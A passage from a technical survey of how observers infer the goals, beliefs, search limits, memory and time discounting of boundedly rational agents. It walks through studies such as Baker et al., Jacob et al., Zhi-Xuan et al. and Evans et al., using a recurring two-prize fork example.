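A policy can be robust even if the method misjudges what the agent believes. At the fork, the record contains only left turns, so the fit pushes T̂ towards a model in which the right-hand path leads nowhere. Going left then safely copies the agent's behaviour, but the conclusion that the agent expects nothing from the right-hand path comes from the method. A high λ also assumes that the agent is well informed wherever it has been recorded, which suits experts. Wei and colleagues leave the choice of a prior for biased agents to future work.

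### Beliefs about the present situation

An agent that cannot see everything has to plan with its belief state. The standard model for this is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent receives observations o that depend on the hidden state with probability O(o | s). After taking action a and observing o, an ideal agent updates its belief state b to

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

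The sum predicts which state the world has probably moved to, and the factor in front raises the probability of states in which the observation was likely.

Suppose the agent reaches the fork believing there is a 0.3 chance that B is there, then notices a faint light on the right. The light shows 80% of the time when B is there and 20% of the time when it is not. The agent's estimate rises to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or 0.63. If it still goes left, B is worth at most 2.4 times as much to it as A, compared with 5.08 times without the light. An observer who knows what the agent has seen can therefore learn more from its choices.

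In this model, the agent plans by choosing an action for each belief state. An action can be worthwhile because of what it lets the agent see, so an agent may take a detour to look, and the detour can reveal both a belief and a preference. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a student looking for lunch. He can see a Korean food truck in the near parking spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the building, finds a Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watch this conclude that he wanted Mexican food most and had expected to find a Mexican truck, although none appears in the scene.

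Baker and colleagues' model reaches this conclusion by working backwards from the student's route to his beliefs and preferences. It uses a grid of possible initial beliefs and possible values for the three trucks. For each combination, it computes what the student can see from each position, updates his belief state, and plans his route with a small penalty for every step. Bayes' rule then raises the probability of the combinations under which his actual steps were likely.

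In the first experiment, 16 people watched animated scenes of this kind and rated what the student wanted and what he had initially believed. Across 73 scenes, the model's estimates correlated with their average ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. In a version where the student always knows the trucks' locations, the correlations were 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs. A version where walking takes no effort did only slightly better, because effort indicates how much the student wants something. A simple rule based on the direction of movement matched the belief ratings almost as well as the full model (0.77) but did worse on desires (0.62).

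In a second experiment, people could not see the trucks and had to infer their locations from the path of someone who could. The full model's correlation with their answers was 0.91, and no alternative did better than 0.63.

The high figure for desires comes mostly from differences between seven broad types of scene. Within a type, the model's finer predictions had almost no relation to people's ratings of desires, though they did have some relation to the ratings of beliefs. Moreover, the experiments measure agreement with human judges, and an animated student has no real beliefs for the judges to be right about. They are good evidence that people infer beliefs and desires together in roughly this way. They are weaker evidence that the inference would be correct for a real student. (An earlier model by Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman combines such false beliefs with temptation.)

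### What an animal thinks the task is

Neuroscientists face a version of this problem when they train animals, because an animal may misunderstand the task. Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, start from the idea that an animal whose behavior looks suboptimal may be acting optimally under its own internal model of the world. Inverse rational control looks for the internal model that best explains the animal's actions. An animal with a wrong model of the dynamics also draws wrong conclusions from what it sees, so both kinds of false belief can occur together.

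*Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) applied the idea to foraging, in problems small enough to write out as tables. For larger problems, planning from scratch under every candidate model would take too long. Kwon, Daptardar and colleagues (2020) instead train a single policy on many environments with known parameters, so that it can act appropriately under any of them. They then use that policy to search for the parameters that fit the behaviour. Wei and colleagues object that this works only if the researcher knows beforehand which range of environments to train on.

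Similar methods apply to people in perception experiments. *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* models people who follow a moving target on a screen with a mouse. It estimates how uncertain they are about the positions of the target and the cursor, how variable their movements are, how effortful they find moving, and how their beliefs about the target's motion differ from the motion the experimenter programmed.

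### Forgetting

In the models of Baker and colleagues and of Kwon and colleagues, the agent remembers perfectly what it has seen. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) gives the agent a faulty memory with a single parameter, θ. At every step, each remembered sighting of an important object has probability θ of being replaced by a blank. The agent then recomputes its belief state from its remaining memories, because losing an old memory can undo earlier conclusions. It otherwise plans well, and its policy accounts for its forgetfulness.

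If the agent always sees B from a hill three steps before the fork and θ is 0.5, it still remembers B at the fork one time in eight, and goes right on those visits. On the others it relies on its low estimate of B's probability and goes left. An observer would see about seven left turns for every right turn, which is close to the nine-to-one record that the Boltzmann rule attributes to noise.

Zhu and colleagues infer θ while watching the agent, using a nested particle filter. A particle filter represents a probability distribution by a collection of weighted guesses. Here the outer collection holds guesses at θ, and each of these has its own inner collection of guesses at what the agent currently remembers. After each observed action, the filter moves every guessed memory forward by one step, turning some sightings into blanks, and computes the resulting belief state. It then multiplies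 the weight of each guessed memory by the probability that an agent with that belief would have taken the observed action. A guess at θ gains weight if the action was likely given its guessed memories.

Zhu and colleagues assume that the filter is given the true dynamics, the observation probabilities and the form of the forgetting. It also needs the agent's goal, because it relies on policies they trained beforehand on the task's reward, one for each of eleven values of θ. Only θ and the contents of the agent's memory are unknown, so the method infers a weakness in an agent whose goal the observer already knows.

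All the tests are simulations. In a small maze, the agent has to look at an object in one room, remember it, and walk to the matching end of a corridor. With perfect memory, it looks once and goes straight to the matching end. At θ = 0.4 it stays to look several times, at 0.7 it goes back to check, and at 1 it guesses without looking. These patterns differ enough for the filter to identify θ quickly. The filter's average error fell by 90% within 45 steps and was below 0.01 after 100, although values such as 0.4 and 0.6 were hard to tell apart at first.

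Zhu and colleagues also trained a simulated assistant that uses the filter's estimates. It mostly did nothing for agents with good memories, reminded moderately forgetful ones of what they had seen, and told the most forgetful ones which way to go. In these tests, the simulated agents forgot in exactly the way the filter assumed, and their true θ was always one of the values it considered. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that such a simple model of memory is probably not enough for realistic agents.

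## Agents that search only so far ahead

An agent with accurate beliefs can still miss prize B if it stops searching too soon. Suppose the agent at the fork searches four steps ahead and treats anything beyond that as worth nothing. Its search finds A, two steps away, but never reaches B, six steps away. It goes left as long as A has positive value to it, however much it values B.

An observer who knows about the four-step limit can infer from the left turns only that the agent likes A. The turns put no bound on B's value. The agent could hate B or like it fifty times as much as A.

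The observer can learn more by moving the prizes. With B four steps away, the agent compares 0.81 A with 0.66 B, so a right turn shows that B is worth at least 1.23 A. Moving both prizes can also reveal the search limit. If an agent has unlimited search and a fixed discount factor, its choice between two given prizes depends only on how much further away B is than A, so if it prefers B at three steps to A at one step, it also prefers B at five steps to A at three. An agent that searches four steps and values B at 2 A goes right in the first case and left in the second, which an optimal agent would not do for any pair of prize values.

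### Errors that depend on how hard the answer is to find

Under the Boltzmann rule, the chance of a mistake depends only on how much value the agent loses by making it. With A worth 1, B worth 2 and β at 5, as before, the agent goes left with probability 0.22. Suppose a small maze replaces the right-hand path. The shortest route to B still takes six steps, but five junctions along the way each offer a wrong turn. Both actions at the fork are worth the same as before, so the rule still gives 0.22. But a person who would walk straight to B along an open path might well give up on the maze and take A.

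*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) illustrates this with an agent that chooses an orange star over a blue one when it can easily find both. When the route to the orange star becomes harder to find but not longer, the agent goes for the blue star. No reward makes an optimal agent behave in both ways. An observer who knows that the agent's search is limited can still infer that it prefers the orange star, and could help it by hinting which way to start.

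Some models let β vary from state to state. This allows more errors in difficult states but still cannot produce an agent that reliably takes the wrong path.

Adjusting the reward does not always compensate for ignoring an agent's limits. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) examines a related limit, in which a simulated driver pays too little attention to some objects on the road. The researchers generated 100 journeys from this driver, then fitted reward weights, β, a rate of random choice and a discount factor while assuming full attention. Even the best combination did not capture the driver's behaviour.

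### The search budget as a hidden variable

Jacob and colleagues infer how much an agent computes along with its goal. In their latent inference budget model, several agents share one reward R but differ in how much they compute. At each step, agent i draws a budget k from a distribution p(k | η_i) with agent-specific parameters η_i. It then runs a planning procedure for k units of computation and uses the result to choose an action.

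The observer sees the action but not the budget, so the probability of an action is an average over every budget the agent might have had:

π(a | s) = Σ_k p(k | η_i) π(a | s; R, k)

The method searches for the R and the η_i that make the recorded actions most probable. If the agent at the fork always searches at least two steps and takes the better of the prizes it finds, its record of nine left turns and one right turn fits a search that reaches B one time in ten. The agent turned right when it found B, so B must be worth at least 1.52 A. If the agent always saw both prizes, a left turn would instead mean that B is worth at most 1.52 A.

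To compute the sum over budgets, the observer needs the result of the agent's planner for every possible k. Jacob and colleagues avoid a separate run for each k by using anytime algorithms, which improve their answer step by step and can stop at any point. Each step takes a fixed amount of work and produces a result that can be used to choose an action. If every unit of budget takes the same amount of work, a single run that records its answer after each unit covers budgets from 1 to 20 in 20 units of work, while separate runs would take 210.

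The first test of the model used mazes with five exits, each with its own reward. An agent looks k moves ahead and estimates the value of each position it could reach with a rule of thumb, an average of the exits' rewards with weights that depend on their distance. It then chooses a direction by the Boltzmann rule. The test used five simulated agents, with k set to 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20.

The latent budget model predicted 44% of the agents' next moves in new positions. A Boltzmann model with a fitted β predicted 20%, a model that always searched 20 moves ahead predicted 16%, and one that did not search predicted 5%. These three models did worse than guessing randomly among the four directions, which would be right 25% of the time. The latent budget model also recovered the five budgets almost perfectly, while the Boltzmann model's estimates of β did not differ between an agent that looked one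 move ahead and one that looked 20 moves ahead.

Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the method under ideal conditions. They generated the data with the same model they then fitted, and gave the observer the correct rule of thumb. They attribute the remaining errors entirely to the inferred rewards. Some errors would probably remain even with the right rewards, because the agents choose partly at random. But if the inferred rewards do explain most of the errors, the method recovered the agents' search depth much better than their rewards.

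The rule of thumb also makes rewards easier to infer in the mazes than at the fork. Even an agent that looks one move ahead gives some weight to every exit, so its moves carry some information about distant rewards. How much an observer can learn about places beyond the agent's search depends on what the agent assumes about them.

### Budgets in a language game

Jacob and colleagues then studied people, using records of 948 games with about 47,000 rounds in total. In each round, a speaker describes one of three colours and a listener has to pick it out. A speaker may call a colour "purple" on its own, but "blue" if another of the three is more obviously purple. The model starts with a listener who takes words literally. A more sophisticated speaker chooses words according to how likely this listener is to pick the right colour, a more sophisticated listener reasons about that speaker, and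 so on. Each iteration of this reasoning uses one unit of budget.

The inferred budgets look sensible. Speakers seemed to reason about the listener only when the colours were hardest to tell apart. When the researchers grouped pairs of players by how often they won, the weakest pairs always seemed to speak literally, while the stronger ones sometimes reasoned about the listener. The fitted β values showed no such clear pattern.

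However, the budget model hardly improved predictions of the intended colour. A literal model, which does not reason about the other player, was right 83.3% of the time. The budget model was right 84.0% of the time with a separate budget distribution for each skill level, and 82.7% with one for each level of difficulty. A Boltzmann model was right 83.9% and 83.5% of the time in the same two cases. The listener model is given all three colours, so even the literal version is accurate and a budget can add little. The case for the budgets therefore rests on how well they match skill and difficulty. Jacob and colleagues also applied the model to chess, where the goal is known and only the players' budgets have to be inferred.

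### Plans made a piece at a time

The budget model draws a new budget at every step and keeps no plan between steps. People often plan for a while, follow the plan, and plan again when it runs out. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models agents that work this way.

The agent has one goal from a known list. If its current plan covers the present situation, it takes the next planned action. Otherwise it draws a random limit on how many situations it will examine, which averages 38 in most of the experiments. It then searches outwards from where it is, tending to explore the situation with the lowest estimated total distance, which is the distance to that situation plus a rough guess at the remaining distance to the goal. When it reaches the limit, it follows the path to the last situation it examined and then plans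 again.

The observer's algorithm, sequential inverse plan search, reverses this process with a particle filter, the method that Zhu and colleagues use to track memory. Each particle is a guess at the agent's goal and current partial plan. The algorithm runs the planner only for particles whose plans have run out, so it doesn't have to solve the whole problem for every goal in advance. When too few particles hold most of the probability weight, it drops the unlikely ones. It can also propose new goals, or revise a plan from about the point where the plan stopped matching the agent's behaviour.

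An observer that models the agent as making partial plans can infer its goal even when it fails. In one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' puzzles, an agent walks through a maze to collect one of three coloured gems, some of them behind locked doors, and each key opens only one door. The agent wants the blue gem, but it ignores two keys it will need later and uses its only key on the first door in the way, which leaves every gem out of reach. Sequential inverse plan search identifies the blue gem as the goal, because an agent that searches only a short way ahead and ignores doors when estimating distance would do exactly this. A Boltzmann model favours the red gem, and its estimate stops changing once no gem is reachable, because every action is then equally useless for every goal.

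The fork can produce the same kind of mistake. Suppose the left-hand path starts toward B and then bends away. An agent that wants B and judges its progress by straight-line distance may go left and never reach B, so its left turn is evidence that it wants B.

The Boltzmann model can also infer the wrong goal when an agent turns back. It assumes noise in each action, so it can treat walking back to fetch a forgotten key as a series of random slips by an agent pursuing a different goal. In a pilot study, eight people watched ten such journeys, six of them inefficient or failed, and judged the agent's goal as each journey unfolded. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with those of sequential inverse plan search and at 0.51 with those of a Boltzmann model, even though the researchers had given the Boltzmann model the observed routes in advance to help it compute its values.

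Sequential inverse plan search has a smaller advantage on larger sets of simulated journeys. Three-quarters of the way through each gem puzzle, it ranked the right gem first 74% of the time, compared with 80% for the assisted Boltzmann model. It gave the right gem a higher average probability, however, at 0.61 against 0.42. It took 0.86 seconds per step, while the assisted Boltzmann model took 7 seconds and an unassisted one, which did no better than chance, took 154 seconds.

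Zhi-Xuan and colleagues generated the inefficient journeys in these sets with their own agent model, so they also tested the method on journeys by five people. It ranked the right goal first 79% of the time in the gem puzzles and 73% in a word-building task with five possible words. These are good results for inferring goals without knowing how the people planned. But the method chooses from a short list of goals that the researcher supplies, and in these tests the agent either wanted each goal or did not. At the fork, the method could identify whether the agent was after A or B, but not that the agent valued B twice as much as A.

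### Mistakes of goal, plan and action

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) extends this agent so that it can make three kinds of mistake. It may temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one, for example by spelling "paer" instead of "pear". It may plan too little, as before. At each step, there is also a small probability that it does something other than what it planned.

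The researchers compared the model's inferences with the judgements of people who watched animated agents and said, at several points, which goals seemed most likely. They tested 18 people on the gem puzzles and 27 on a task in which the agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words. The full model's correlation with the average judgement was 0.87 on the gems and 0.86 on the blocks. Overall, these correlations were higher than those for a Boltzmann model or for versions of the full model with one kind of mistake removed.

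In one puzzle, an agent that wants the red gem uses a key too early and can no longer reach it. People and the full model both recognised the agent's goal as soon as it opened the first door. The Boltzmann model instead shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one still reachable without a key. When an agent misspelt "pear" as "paer", the Boltzmann model favoured "reap", because the agent could reach it in fewer moves than "pear".

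When the only errors were slips in carrying out a plan, simpler models matched people's judgements on the gem puzzles slightly more closely than the full model did. The Boltzmann model also did well on short-sighted plans in the block task, probably because the agents needed only one or two moves to undo their mistakes, which looks much like noise. Alanqary and colleagues designed the journeys to show particular mistakes, and chose each model's parameters to maximise its correlation with the same judgements used to evaluate it. Across the range of parameter values they checked, the full model usually stayed ahead.

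The comparison is with human observers, as in the food-truck experiments of Baker and colleagues, and it supports the idea that people allow for several kinds of error when they infer a goal. In the block task, people noticed that something had gone wrong in 70% of the flawed journeys they were asked about, but correctly identified a slip of action only 20% of the time. Evidently they could infer the goal without identifying the mistake.

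### Later versions of the search

Researchers still use sequential inverse plan search, but some have dropped its limited planner. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models…* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn a written description and pictures into a formal model of the situation. An extension of the search then jointly infers goals, the value of each goal, beliefs and the cost of actions, so goals no longer have to be simply wanted or not. But the agent chooses actions by the Boltzmann rule, using values that a fast planner estimates, so the agent's errors are again modeled as noise in its choice of action.

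*Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) keeps the particle filter but gives every combination of goal and belief its own particle, which is possible when there are few combinations.

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) argues that a step-by-step Boltzmann likelihood takes too much computation for a robot arm, because the observer would have to solve a planning problem for many partial movements under many candidate goals. Much of that computation would also be unnecessary, since a person demonstrating a task rarely makes a new decision at every instant. The method instead checks whether the whole demonstration achieves a candidate goal and whether it can be divided into the steps of a candidate plan.

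### What a known horizon leaves undetermined

Even an observer who knows how far ahead the agent plans may not be able to recover its goal. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) studies controllers that plan a fixed number of steps ahead, take the first step, and plan again, as many engineered systems do. The controlled system responds linearly to the controls, and the controller minimizes a sum of linear and quadratic terms in the state and the controls.

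Under these assumptions, the first action is always a linear function of the state plus a constant. With one state variable and one control, the policy is therefore a straight line, which is fully described by its slope and intercept. The objective has three unknown coefficients once the observer fixes its overall scale, so the observer cannot determine all of them, however many actions it sees. More generally, with n state variables and m controls, the observer can recover at most m(n + 1) unknown coefficients.

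Additional observations often provide no more information about the objective. In the one-variable case, the actions in two different states determine the line. Every objective that fits those two observations also predicts the same action in every other state, as long as the planning horizon and the dynamics stay the same. An observer can therefore predict the controller perfectly without knowing what it is trying to achieve.

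### Search depth that varies with the situation

How far people look ahead also varies. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which time pressure made people plan less deeply and the prospect of a large loss made them abandon a line of thought. The paper models this with a single reward and several policies, each with its own planning depth. A policy with depth h adds up the reward over h steps and uses a learned estimate of the reward after that. Another learned function, the router, assigns a probability to each depth in each state.

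The method learns the reward by adversarial training. The policies are trained to imitate people, while a second network, which contains the reward, learns to tell the policies' behaviour from people's. Kim and colleagues then fit the router with the policies held fixed.

The experiments used recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road on foot and of 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. The table gives the share of people's actions that each method predicted correctly in situations it had not been trained on.

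| Method | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited horizon (standard method) | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Depths mixed, same mixture throughout an episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Depths mixed, mixture varies with the state | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, no reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Letting the search depth vary within an episode gave better predictions than a fixed mixture did. But direct imitation, which does not explain the behaviour, predicted better still.

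Modelling search depth did not change the inferred rewards much. The rewards from the new and standard methods correlated at about 0.75 for the road crossing and 0.86 for overtaking. Rewards from two runs of the new method correlated only slightly more, at about 0.80 and 0.87. The participants' true rewards are unknown, so the study cannot show that either method's estimate is closer to them.

The inferred depths are uncertain. For overtaking, estimates of how much a person's depth changed near another car were only weakly consistent between training runs. People whose inferred depth varied less while crossing the road reported more anxiety, but this relationship was no longer statistically significant once Kim and colleagues controlled for task performance.

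Estimating search depth from an agent's choices gives the depth it acts on, which may be less than the depth it searched. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reports such a gap in language models, whose moves in a game reflect little of the deeper search they write out.

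## Agents with short horizons or changing preferences over time

An agent may know where prize B is and plan far enough ahead to reach it, yet still go left toward A because it heavily discounts a reward six steps away. If its discount factor γ is 0.9, going left implies that B is worth at most 1.52 times A. If γ is 0.5, going left is worth 0.25 A and going right is worth 0.016 B, so B could be worth up to 16 times A.

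### Three ways to undervalue the future

A finite horizon and a low discount factor are both forms of myopia. An agent with a finite horizon gives full weight to rewards up to some number of steps ahead and ignores later ones. It chooses like an agent with limited search depth, although it may know that the later rewards exist. An agent with a low discount factor considers all rewards, but each step of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion.

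Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1 + kt), where k sets the strength of discounting. The weight falls quickly over the first few steps and slowly after that. If k is 1 and each step is a day, an agent prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. People show similar preference reversals in experiments.

As with limited search, an observer can tell these agents apart by moving both prizes, here ten steps further away. The table gives the highest value of B, as a multiple of A, at which each agent still goes left.

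| Weight on a reward t steps away | Prizes 2 and 6 steps away | Prizes 12 and 16 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9^t | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| 0.5^t | 16 | 16 |
| 1/(1 + t) | 2.33 | 1.31 |
| 1 up to 12 steps, then 0 | 1 | no limit |

The extra distance makes the hyperbolic agent more willing to wait for B, but it puts B beyond the other agent's 12-step planning horizon.

The hyperbolic agent's preference can therefore change as it walks. Suppose it values A at 1 and B at 2 before discounting, and starts ten steps before the fork. At the start, B's discounted value is 0.118 and A's is 0.077, so the agent sets out for B. At the fork, A's discounted value is 0.33 and B's is 0.29, so it goes left to A. The same reversal happens whenever B's undiscounted value is between 1.31 and 2.33 times A's. The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that only exponential discounting, with a constant γ, never produces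 such reversals.

### Naive and sophisticated planners

An agent whose preferences will change has to predict its own later choices to plan. A naive planner assumes its preferences will stay the same, while a sophisticated planner correctly predicts that they will change.

Suppose a side track leaves the path ten steps before the fork and reaches B in 18 steps, two more than the route through the fork. The naive agent expects to choose B at the fork, so it skips the side track, but it chooses A when it gets there. The sophisticated agent knows that it would choose A at the fork. At the start of the side track, the discounted value of A is 0.077 A, while that of B by the side track is 0.105 A, so the agent takes the side track. If B were worth more than 2.33 A, the agent would choose B at the fork and would not need the detour. If B were worth less than 1.46 A, it would rather continue to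 A. An observer who knows that the agent is sophisticated can therefore infer from the detour that B is worth between 1.46 and 2.33 times A.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) adds a third type, the resolute planner, which sticks to the plan that looked best at the start. In the paper's example, buying a gym membership gives a reward of −1, exercising a step later gives −16, and the benefit a step after that gives 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start. Once the agent has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, and going home is worth 0. A resolute agent buys the membership and exercises, a naive one buys it and goes home, and a sophisticated one never buys it. With exponential discounting, all three would behave the same way.

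### Inferring preferences from lapses

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a method that infers an agent's preferences together with its false beliefs and its type of discounting. The agents look for somewhere to eat on a small grid with a Vegetarian Cafe, a Noodle Shop and two branches of a Donut Store, one close to the starting point and the other on the shortest route to the cafe.

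Alice walks along the shortest route to the cafe but turns off at the second Donut Store and eats there. No fixed preference explains this well. If she had wanted a donut, she would have gone to the first branch, which was closer, and if she had wanted the cafe, she would have kept walking. A naive planner would behave this way. Beth reaches the cafe by a longer route that avoids the second Donut Store, as a sophisticated planner might.

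In the model, the value of an action depends on a delay d, which is how far in the future the agent imagines taking it:

Q_d(s, a) = R(s, a) / (1 + kd) + E[Q_d+1(s′, a′)]

The agent always chooses its current action by the Boltzmann rule with delay d = 0. The two types differ only in how they predict the next action, a′. The naive agent assumes that it will choose a′ by comparing values at delay d + 1, so it predicts its later choice using the discounting it applies now. The sophisticated agent assumes that it will compare values at delay 0, as it in fact will. Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a donut shop can tempt a nearby agent even if its total reward is no higher than another restaurant's.

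Evans and colleagues allow for false beliefs by giving the agent a belief state, for example about which restaurants are open. The observer must then infer five things: the rewards, the initial beliefs, the agent's type (no discounting, naive or sophisticated), k and β. Each has a uniform prior over a limited range. For every combination of values on a grid, the method multiplies the prior probability by the probability that an agent with those values would have taken the observed steps.

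From Alice's walk, the method infers that she is either naive or very noisy. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than the donut, since she set out for it, but not by enough to resist the donut. If the Noodle Shop on Beth's route turns out to be closed, another possible explanation for her walk is that she wanted noodles and believed the shop was open. The more confident the method assumes she was that it was open, the more she must have liked noodles for her route to make sense.

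Evans and colleagues also considered an agent that ate at the Donut Store on two walks, then took the same detour as Beth on a third and ate at the cafe. The method gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the cafe. A version that did not allow for changing preferences inferred that the agent preferred donuts and attributed the detour to noise.

To check these conclusions, the researchers asked people to explain the same walks:

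- In the first experiment, 120 people learned that the agent knew the area and saw two earlier walks that suggested it liked the cafe. They rated four explanations for either Alice's or Beth's walk. The highest ratings went to giving in to temptation for Alice and avoiding it for Beth.
- In the second, 31 people explained Alice's walk and 40 explained Beth's in their own words, without any background information. The three most common kinds of explanation were also the three that the model found most likely. Both people and the model favoured false beliefs and simple preferences over changing preferences, which fit the walks only for a narrow range of rewards.
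- In the third, 50 people saw the three walks, and 54% thought that the agent preferred the cafe.

The last figure is a share of people and the model's 0.59 is a degree of belief, so they aren't directly comparable, though they are close. With only 27 people out of 50, the figure is also too close to an even split to establish a majority. Still, it shows that many people don't assume that the option an agent chooses most often is the one it values most. The standard here is human judgement, as it was for Baker and colleagues' food trucks, and Evans and colleagues name finding a better standard as a priority.

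In slides for a talk on this work, Evans and colleagues apply the approach to procrastination. Someone promises to comment on a friend's paper, which takes a day of tedious work, and then puts it off every day until the deadline. An optimal agent would either do the work promptly or never promise. A naive agent promises because it expects to do the work the next day, and it expects the same each day after that. An observer who assumes optimal planning infers that the person cares little about helping and acts very erratically. An observer who allows for discounting infers that the person cares more, though still not much, since a very strong wish to help would have prevented the delay.

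The slides also describe two kinds of myopia. One agent ignores all rewards after a certain time. The other counts later rewards but ignores the value of information it would gain after a certain time. Either agent might keep returning to a restaurant it knows because it sees no benefit in trying another, and an observer could mistake this for a strong preference for that restaurant.

### Why knowing the discounting is not enough

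Evans and colleagues' method relies partly on its uniform priors, and Skalse and Abate's theorem shows why data alone are not enough. The theorem concerns an observer who has unlimited data and knows the environment, β and exactly how the agent discounts. The observer wants to use the inferred reward to choose well under a different discount function, for example to help a hyperbolic agent act as a patient, exponential one would.

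For any two discount functions that differ at some delay short enough to occur, there is an environment in which every reward can be paired with another that leads to the same behaviour in an agent using the first function, but to different behaviour under the second. If the agent's discounting is not exponential, an observer in such an environment can't tell from its behaviour which policy is optimal under exponential discounting. This holds for naive, sophisticated and resolute versions of Boltzmann rationality. A companion theorem extends the result to nearly every environment in which episodes have a fixed maximum length, as long as the two functions give different weights to a one-step delay.

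The proof relies on the fact that Boltzmann choice probabilities depend only on differences in value, so they stay the same when every option gains the same amount. At the fork, a hyperbolic agent with k = 1 divides the value of A by 3 and the value of B by 7. Raising A by 3x and B by 7x therefore adds x to the value of each path and leaves the agent's behavior unchanged. For example, suppose A is worth 1 and B is worth 2. Setting x to −0.25 makes both prizes worth 0.25. The left path is ahead by about 0.048 with either set of prizes, so the agent goes left equally often. But a helper who discounts with γ = 0.9 should send the agent right under the original prizes and left under the changed ones, because the prizes are then equal and A is closer.

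The same trick works on an agent that discounts exponentially, but it does no harm if the helper uses the agent's own γ, because the gap between the paths is then the same for both. The harm comes from applying the inferred reward with a discount function other than the agent's, which is what modelling discounting as a bias is meant to allow.

The theorem shows that a rival reward always exists, but the rival may be implausible. Knowing that A was worth 1 would rule out the rival at the fork, and in larger problems a good prior might rule out most rivals. The helper must also choose which discount function to use. Evans and colleagues treat undiscounted rewards as what the agent really wants. In Armstrong's terms this is a normative assumption, because behaviour alone can't show whether the agent's wishes ten steps before the fork should take priority over its wishes at the fork.

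### Estimating the discount factor

The observer usually has to infer the discount function too. Economists have long known that choices alone do not determine the discount factor γ, because for any value of γ some set of payoffs explains the data perfectly. Many of them set it to a plausible figure such as 0.95. Others try to estimate it by finding two situations in which an action has the same immediate payoff but different later consequences. An agent that cares about the future should choose differently in the two.

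*Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) gives the example of a US drug insurance plan. Patients paid 25% of each additional cost until their spending for the year reached $2,510, and then the full cost until it reached $5,726. A completely myopic patient would cut back only after reaching $2,510, while one who looks ahead would start when close to it.

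Abbring and Daljord show that such a comparison narrows γ to a finite set of values, apart from possible values very close to 1, but not necessarily to a single one. More than one value can fit because the difference in choices reflects γ multiplied by the difference in value between the two futures, which also depends on γ. In one example with three states and two actions, γ could be either 0.34 or 0.95. The comparison gives a single value in problems where one action wipes out the effects of earlier ones, as when a bus company replaces an engine. If no value of γ fits, the model is wrong.

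At the fork, two comparisons are enough to find the discount factor γ of an agent that discounts exponentially. The observer records how often the agent goes left when B is 6, 8 and 10 steps away. Each time B moves farther away, the log-odds of a left turn rise, and the second rise is γ² times the first. At γ = 0.9, the second rise is 81% as large as the first.

Economists also use a simpler model of present bias, in which the agent discounts exponentially and multiplies every delayed reward by an additional fixed factor below 1. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) finds that separating this factor from γ requires at least two comparisons of the kind that Abbring and Daljord study. No number of comparisons at the fork would be enough, because both prizes lie in the future and the extra factor reduces them equally. The observer would have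 to make A available immediately.

### Learning from agents with different horizons

Several agents that share a reward function but have different discount factors can also provide the missing evidence about the reward. If the observer knows the discount factors, two such agents can be enough to determine the reward up to a constant. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where the observer does not know them.

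For any guess at the discount factors, the agents' Boltzmann policies give a set of linear equations, one for each agent, state and action. The unknowns are the reward in each state and each agent's value for each state. Each extra agent adds more equations than unknowns, so wrong guesses soon make the equations inconsistent.

Yao and colleagues tested this in three small worlds, including one with a small reward nearby and a larger one further away. With three agents, they tried every combination of discount factors in steps of 0.01, and only the true combination had a reward that fitted the agents' behaviour. With two agents in one of the worlds, every combination had its own reward that fitted, and about 40% of those rewards led to large errors on new tasks.

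The result for three agents may be less conclusive than it looks, since a search in steps of 0.01 can miss exact solutions between the steps. The result also depends on observing enough different choices. At the fork, each extra agent adds one equation and one unknown discount factor, so adding agents would never be enough to determine the unknowns.

Yao and colleagues' two practical algorithms recover less. In one world, the learned discount factors were about 0, 0.35 and 1, which ranked the agents correctly by patience but did not match the true values. The learned rewards still worked well on new tasks in five of six tests, where average errors were about 0.04 or less. In the sixth, the average error was 0.21.

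The method assumes that the agents have the same goals. If one agent goes left at the fork and another goes right, it attributes the difference to patience, even if the first agent dislikes B. Yao and colleagues leave the case where both goals and horizons vary to future work.

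## Agents that pay a cost for information

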